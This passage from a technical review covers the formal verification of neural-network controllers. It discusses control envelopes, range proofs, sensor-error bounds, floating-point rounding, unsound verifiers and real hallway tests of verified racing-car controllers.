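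|aᵢ| · (uᵢ − lᵢ)

where aᵢ is the bound's slope for input i and uᵢ − lᵢ is the input's range. A wide input that hardly affects the bound is then left whole. If only two of twelve inputs matter, cutting each of those two into eight parts makes 64 boxes, while halving all twelve inputs just once makes 4,096. Li and colleagues usually prefer this rule but say that it doesn't always improve on the simpler one.

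### Using samples inside a proof

Samples can help a verifier discard boxes when the aim is to find the most extreme output. Suppose α,β-CROWN is used to minimize a function. In each box, it computes a certified lower bound and runs a gradient search for a low value. The function reaches m, the lowest value found in any box, so a box with a lower bound above m can't contain the minimum. The tool discards such boxes and splits the rest.

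The result is still a proof, because only certified bounds justify discarding a box. If the search stops early, the true minimum is at most m and at least the lowest certified bound among the remaining boxes. Poor samples slow the search but can't make this range wrong.

The toy controller c(x) = 0.5x + ReLU(60(x − 0.99)) shows how much one good sample can help a verifier find the maximum output. Evaluating the controller at x = 1 gives 1.1. The output is provably at most 0.495 for every x up to 0.99, so the verifier can discard 99% of the input range.

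This approach might suit the step in which Gupta and colleagues measured how far each failing controller's outputs could go, which took about 22 hours. The developer could stop it at any time and still have a valid range. However, Li and colleagues don't include rounding down in the operations they list for α,β-CROWN, so someone would first have to add bounds for spiking neurons.

Samples can also form part of a certified bound if there is a proven limit on how much the function can change between them. Ladner and Althoff bound a smooth activation function by replacing it with a straight line and accounting for the largest difference between the two. One option they give for bounding that difference is to sample it at even intervals and add an allowance based on the function's maximum slope. This is the grid proof applied to a single neuron. It takes little time because the neuron has only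 one input, and the slope limit is reliable because the activation function is known exactly.

Without such a limit, sampled bounds don't prove the controller safe. The toy controller's second ReLU never exceeds 0.3 at the 100 evenly spaced test inputs, but a verifier that used 0.3 as the neuron's upper bound would wrongly certify the controller as safe.

### Analysing the plant once

Closed-loop verification normally repeats the analysis of the plant every time the network changes. The method of Teuber and colleagues, VerSAILLE, separates the two:

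1. Write down a control envelope, which is a rule that says which commands are allowed in each state. Prove in a theorem prover that any controller that follows it keeps the plant safe.
2. Derive from that proof a formula for the allowed commands, and a set of states from which the guarantee holds.
3. Check that the network's command satisfies the formula in every one of those states.

Only the last step involves the network, and it checks a single command instead of a whole run. After retraining, a developer repeats only that step. A network that passes is safe indefinitely, because the proof in step 1 shows that the plant never leaves the covered states. The highway car study by Prebet and colleagues used the same division between a proven rule and a network check.

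For cruise control, the network check took 47 to 300 seconds, depending on the network's size and how the tool approximated the formula. The ARCH-COMP tools took at most 3.2 seconds on their cruise controller, but they proved much less because they covered only 5 seconds of driving from a narrow set of starting states.

Step 3 is difficult because formulas about motion are usually nonlinear, while most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. A car's stopping distance, for example, grows with the square of its speed. Teuber and colleagues' tool encloses each curve between straight pieces and gives the resulting problem to an existing verifier. When the verifier finds a possible violation, the tool identifies the surrounding region where the network is linear and checks the original formula there exactly. One of the two safe collision-avoidance networks needed this exact check because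 the approximation alone produced false counterexamples.

The number of queries also depends on how the tool divides the problem. A simple method could generate up to 39 trillion queries for the collision-avoidance formula. Grouping the cases by input region reduced this to about 19,000.

The main effort in using VerSAILLE is writing and proving the envelope, which developers can skip if a suitable one already exists, as it did for collision avoidance. This effort is easier to justify for a controller that developers will retrain many times than for one they will verify once.

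### Verifying a small controller that follows a large planner

Even with these savings, a closed-loop proof is impractical for some large networks. Generative motion planners, which produce a path for a robot to follow, can have millions of neurons. Nath and colleagues leave the planner unverified and train a small network to steer the robot along the planner's paths. They then verify the closed loop of the small network and the robot.

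The proof covers only the paths that developers have checked, not every path the planner might produce. Developers therefore build a library of verified paths in advance. During operation, the system chooses from this library, imitating the planner's choices where that is safe. The size of the planner no longer affects the proof, but developers have to verify many paths, and there is no guarantee in situations the library doesn't cover.

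## What a formal proof itself leaves open

How much a developer loses by replacing a proof with samples depends on what the proof would have covered. Most proofs about controllers assume a particular model of the plant and sensors, and exact arithmetic. Many also cover only single commands, not whole runs. Tests on the finished system can find failures that such a proof doesn't cover.

### Same range, opposite behaviour

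Gupta and colleagues assume that the original network is safe and conclude that a spiking version is safe too if it stays within the original's output range. A plant with one state variable is enough to test this. Let the next state be

x′ = x + u, with x from −1 to 1

and compare the controllers u = −0.5x and u = +0.5x. Both have outputs from −0.5 to 0.5. The first halves the state at every step, while the second makes it grow by half. Starting from x = 1, ten steps bring the state to about 0.001 with the first controller and about 58 with the second, so the conclusion doesn't follow from the range alone.

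An accuracy check would reject the second controller because its MSE against the first is 1/3. But a controller can pass both checks and still fail. Suppose a third controller copies the first except when x is above 0.999, where it outputs +0.5. It has the same range as the first and an MSE of about 0.0005, but it moves the state from 1 to 1.5 in one step.

The spiking study took its ranges from one control step, so they can't describe a whole drive. For the smaller cruise controller, every command in the safe range of −1.46 to −0.73 slows the car. If the commands never left this range, a car travelling at 30 m/s would stop within about 41 seconds regardless of traffic, so the original controller presumably leaves the range in normal driving. The proof also covers only the starting states, where the car is travelling at 30 to 30.2 m/s, and braking takes it below 30 m/s in under a second.

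Simulating the closed loop can reveal this kind of failure quickly. With u = +0.5x, a run starting at 0.1 passes 1 after six steps. The third controller's failure is harder to catch because it occurs from only one start in 2,000, so 1,000 random runs would find one 39% of the time.

### When staying in range is enough

A range proof is enough to establish safety if the plant can tolerate any sequence of commands in the range. More exactly, there must be a set S of safe states such that any command in the range, applied in any state in S, leads to a state in S. The system must start in S, and the range proof must cover all of S.

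The plant x′ = 0.5x + u meets this condition for commands within ±0.5. If x is between −1 and 1, the next state is at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in size. The plant x′ = x + u doesn't meet it, since a constant command of +0.5 makes the state grow without bound.

Where the condition holds, the network hardly matters for safety. Random commands within ±0.5 would be just as safe, and one line of code that clips each command to that range would make the range proof unnecessary.

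A control envelope, which VerSAILLE uses to prove closed-loop safety, is a more useful requirement because its range of allowed commands depends on the state. *CESAR* (2023) gives the example of a train that may always brake but may accelerate only if it is far enough from the end of the track. To keep x′ = x + u within ±1, the rule is

−1 − x ≤ u ≤ 1 − x

At x = 1, the rule allows commands from −2 to 0. The controller u = −0.5x satisfies the rule in every state, but u = 0.5x breaks it whenever |x| > 2/3.

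For a converted controller, it may be easier to bound how far its command can differ from the original's, as Schwan and colleagues do. If its command is within 0.5 of the original's −0.5x for every state x from −1 to 1, the next state is at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in size, so it stays in that range.

### Verified controllers in a real hallway

Even a closed-loop proof depends on its model. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Case Study* with a small autonomous racing car that drives along a hallway and around a right-angle turn. Its only sensor is a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser rays. They trained twelve networks to turn 21 of these distances into steering commands, then used the tool Verisig to try to prove that the car stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds.

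To limit approximation errors, Ivanov and colleagues divided the 20-centimetre range of starting positions into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide, and used narrower pieces if the proof failed. Verisig completed the proof for ten of the twelve networks. They then tested all twelve on a car in a real hallway with the same dimensions. Each network had ten runs with most reflective surfaces covered and ten with the hallway unmodified. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, which is more lenient than the 0.3-metre clearance required in the proof.

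| Verification result | Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved with 0.5 cm pieces | 7 | 64 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
| Proved only with 0.2 cm pieces | 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Proof not completed | 2 | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The verified networks crashed in 10 of 100 runs with the shiny surfaces covered and in 36 of 100 with them uncovered. The main problem was the sensor model, which assumes that every ray returns the distance to a wall. A shiny surface can deflect a ray, and the LiDAR then detects no obstacle in that direction. Some of these faults occurred even with the surfaces covered.

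Ivanov and colleagues say that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour in the covered hallway. The results suggest that the model was fairly accurate there, but they do not suggest that the proofs identified the better controllers, because the two unverified networks did at least as well as the verified ones.

In the unmodified hallway, the networks with the easiest proofs did best, but this may be due to the algorithm used to train them. Six of the seven came from one training algorithm and were safe in 50 of 60 runs. The seventh came from the other algorithm and was safe in 2 of 10 runs.

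Real tests are essential because a proof can't show that its own model of the system is wrong. A few tests are enough when the fault is common. For example, ten runs would almost always expose a failure that occurs in 36% of runs.

The results can also improve the model. When Ivanov and colleagues made five rays near the turn go missing at random in simulation, four of the networks were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of runs, compared with 0, 4, 9 and 9 out of ten runs on the real car. They couldn't train a network to cope with the missing rays, but they could now reproduce the fault in simulation.

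### Putting sensor errors into the proof

A proof can allow for sensor errors if the developer has a limit on their size. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) does this for the camera-steered taxiing aircraft, assuming that the estimates of its position and heading can each be wrong by up to a fixed amount. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability then works backward from the failure states on a grid to compute all the states from which the worst sequence of errors would take the aircraft off the runway.

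The limits on the errors come from samples. Lin and colleagues measured the errors on test images from a flight simulator and chose limits that covered a given share of them. They verified that an aircraft starting on the centre line would stay safe for 20 seconds with limits that covered up to 99.68% of the observed errors. With 99.7% coverage, the aircraft left the runway in the worst case, although some other controller settings remained safe.

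The 0.32% is the share of images with errors outside the limits, not the aircraft's chance of failure. A single large error may do no harm, and real errors are unlikely to follow the worst possible sequence. But each run uses many images. If the camera took ten a second and the errors were independent, 47% of 20-second runs would include at least one error outside the limits, and the proof wouldn't cover those runs. Errors on a real runway could also be larger than in the simulator. A developer can check this by comparing the network's estimates from real images with accurate position measurements.

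Random tests are much less reliable for finding the worst sequence of errors. In a second case study, a rover drives in the dark and becomes less certain of its position over time. Lin and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs from each state on a grid, with random errors, but missed many unsafe states that the worst-case analysis found. The estimates had stabilised within a tenth of the samples, so their stability was not a sign of accuracy.

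Random errors tend to cancel out, but a dangerous run probably needs errors that push the rover the same way for many steps. If each of 20 errors has to fall in the worse half of its range, the chance of that is about one in a million. A search that chooses the errors would be a better test than random sampling.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round almost every result. With exact real numbers, the toy controller provably never exceeds 1.1, but its computed output at x = 1 is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ above 1.1 in standard 64-bit arithmetic and about 6 × 10⁻⁷ below it in 32-bit arithmetic. Such a small violation is harmless, and a developer can avoid it by proving a slightly stricter limit.

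Solvers also have tolerances. By default, Gurobi accepts a value for an integer variable if it is within 0.00001 of a whole number. The MILP encoding of a spiking neuron multiplies a 0-or-1 variable q by a large constant M. If M is 100,000 and q is 0.00001 when it should be 0, the error can raise the neuron's value by 1, which is enough to add 1 to the size of its spike.

Looser constraints allow extra solutions, so they tend to produce false counterexamples. Running the network on the reported input exposes them. Rounding inside a verifier can also lead to a false proof, which is more dangerous. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding errors to show that two verifiers were unsound.

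Even a proof from a perfectly accurate verifier may not hold for the deployed program, because rounding depends on the precision and on the order of additions, which can change between runs on parallel hardware. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that work normally in some computing environments and misbehave in others. Every verifier they tested missed some of this behaviour.

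Szász and colleagues designed these networks to deceive verifiers, so the result isn't evidence that ordinary controllers often change their behaviour in this way. The result matters most for a network from an untrusted source. They say bound propagation can be sound for deployed code if it follows the code's exact precision, rounding rules and order of operations, and these never vary.

The VNN-COMP 2026 organisers checked every reported counterexample with a fixed version of the same software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible but still dependent on how the software does the calculation.

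### Safety rules with no room for error

A small rounding error can cause a real failure if the safety rule leaves no room for it. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, give the example of a robot that can only move towards a wall. At each control step of length T, it may choose any speed v ≥ 0 that satisfies

p − T·v ≥ 0

where p is its distance from the wall. With exact arithmetic, the robot never hits the wall. But if errors can make its speed slightly too high, it may creep forward even when it chooses zero, and it eventually hits the wall. Braking earlier only delays the collision. The solution is to let the robot reverse and require p − T(v + δ) ≥ 0, where δ is the largest possible error.

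A safety rule is robust if every state has at least one command that remains safe after the worst allowed error. The cruise control rule from the VerSAILLE work had a valid proof but wasn't robust, because it relied on the car braking at exactly its maximum rate. Teuber and colleagues revised the rule and proved it again. They then verified the network with errors of up to 1.0 in its acceleration command, which took 9.3 minutes instead of 2.

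The last step was to generate code with a proven rounding error of at most 1.0. The code uses fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each number as a whole multiple of a small unit. It needed 31 or 32 bits per number, which seems like a lot for an error limit that large. The actual error is probably much smaller, since a guaranteed bound has to allow for the worst rounding at every operation.

Without a proven error bound, a developer can run the deployed code and the verified model on the same inputs and compare their outputs. The largest difference found is only an estimate of the true maximum, but a coding mistake such as a wrong unit or scaling factor would affect most inputs, so a few samples would reveal it. The test has to use the final code on its actual hardware.

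### Verifiers that prove false statements

Verifiers are complicated programs, and some of their proofs are wrong. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from VNN-COMP 2023 in which Marabou reported proving every property in one benchmark. The result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. None of the competing tools had found a counterexample, so comparing the tools' answers couldn't settle whether the proofs were right.

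To test for such errors, Zhou and colleagues trained 26 networks with a total of 206 hidden counterexamples. They trained each network to misclassify chosen inputs by a small margin and to resist gradient attacks on other inputs. Each counterexample makes a property false, so any verifier that reports that property as proven must have a bug. This benchmark exposed bugs in three well-established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. According to Kaulen and colleagues, VNN-COMP 2025 included a version of the benchmark in which every property was false.

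Some verifiers produce a proof that a separate program can check, but Zhou and colleagues note that this is available only for a specific verifier.

Sampling after a proof is another precaution that takes little compute. If an input fails in a region that the verifier declared safe, either the verifier has a bug or the deployed code doesn't match the model. Finding no failures is weaker evidence that the proof is right, since much stronger searches than random sampling missed the hidden counterexamples.

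A developer can avoid the mismatch by verifying the program itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such tasks. In the basic configuration, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no incorrect ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC gave 371 correct answers but reported 121 violations that didn't exist. PeSCo declared 10 unsafe programs safe.

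### What an inconclusive result means

ESBMC's 750 unfinished tasks could include both safe and unsafe programs. Whether a task times out depends on how hard the problem is and which method is used, so a timeout isn't evidence that a controller is unsafe. The two racing-car networks without a completed proof had the same verification result, but in the unmodified hallway one was safe in 8 of 10 runs and the other in none.

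An over-approximation can also leave many safe states undecided. Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV 2.0 on a rover driving near one obstacle. The set of states that NNV couldn't prove safe was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a half-second run and 3.2 times as large for a 2.5-second run. At least two-thirds of the states in NNV's set for the longer run were therefore ones that their method found safe. The comparison is approximate because solving the equations on a grid introduces numerical errors.

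If the safety rule isn't robust, no network can pass a proof that allows for errors, however well the developer trains it. Teuber and colleagues therefore recommend checking the rule first, since otherwise a failed proof doesn't show whether to change the rule or the controller.

After an inconclusive result, sampling is more useful if the verifier has already settled part of the input set. Suppose it proves the property for 97% of inputs and runs out of time on the rest. If 500 random samples from the remaining 3% contain no violations, then violations make up at most 0.6% of that part at 95% confidence, or 0.018% of all inputs. Establishing the same bound by sampling the whole input set would take nearly 17,000 samples with no violations.
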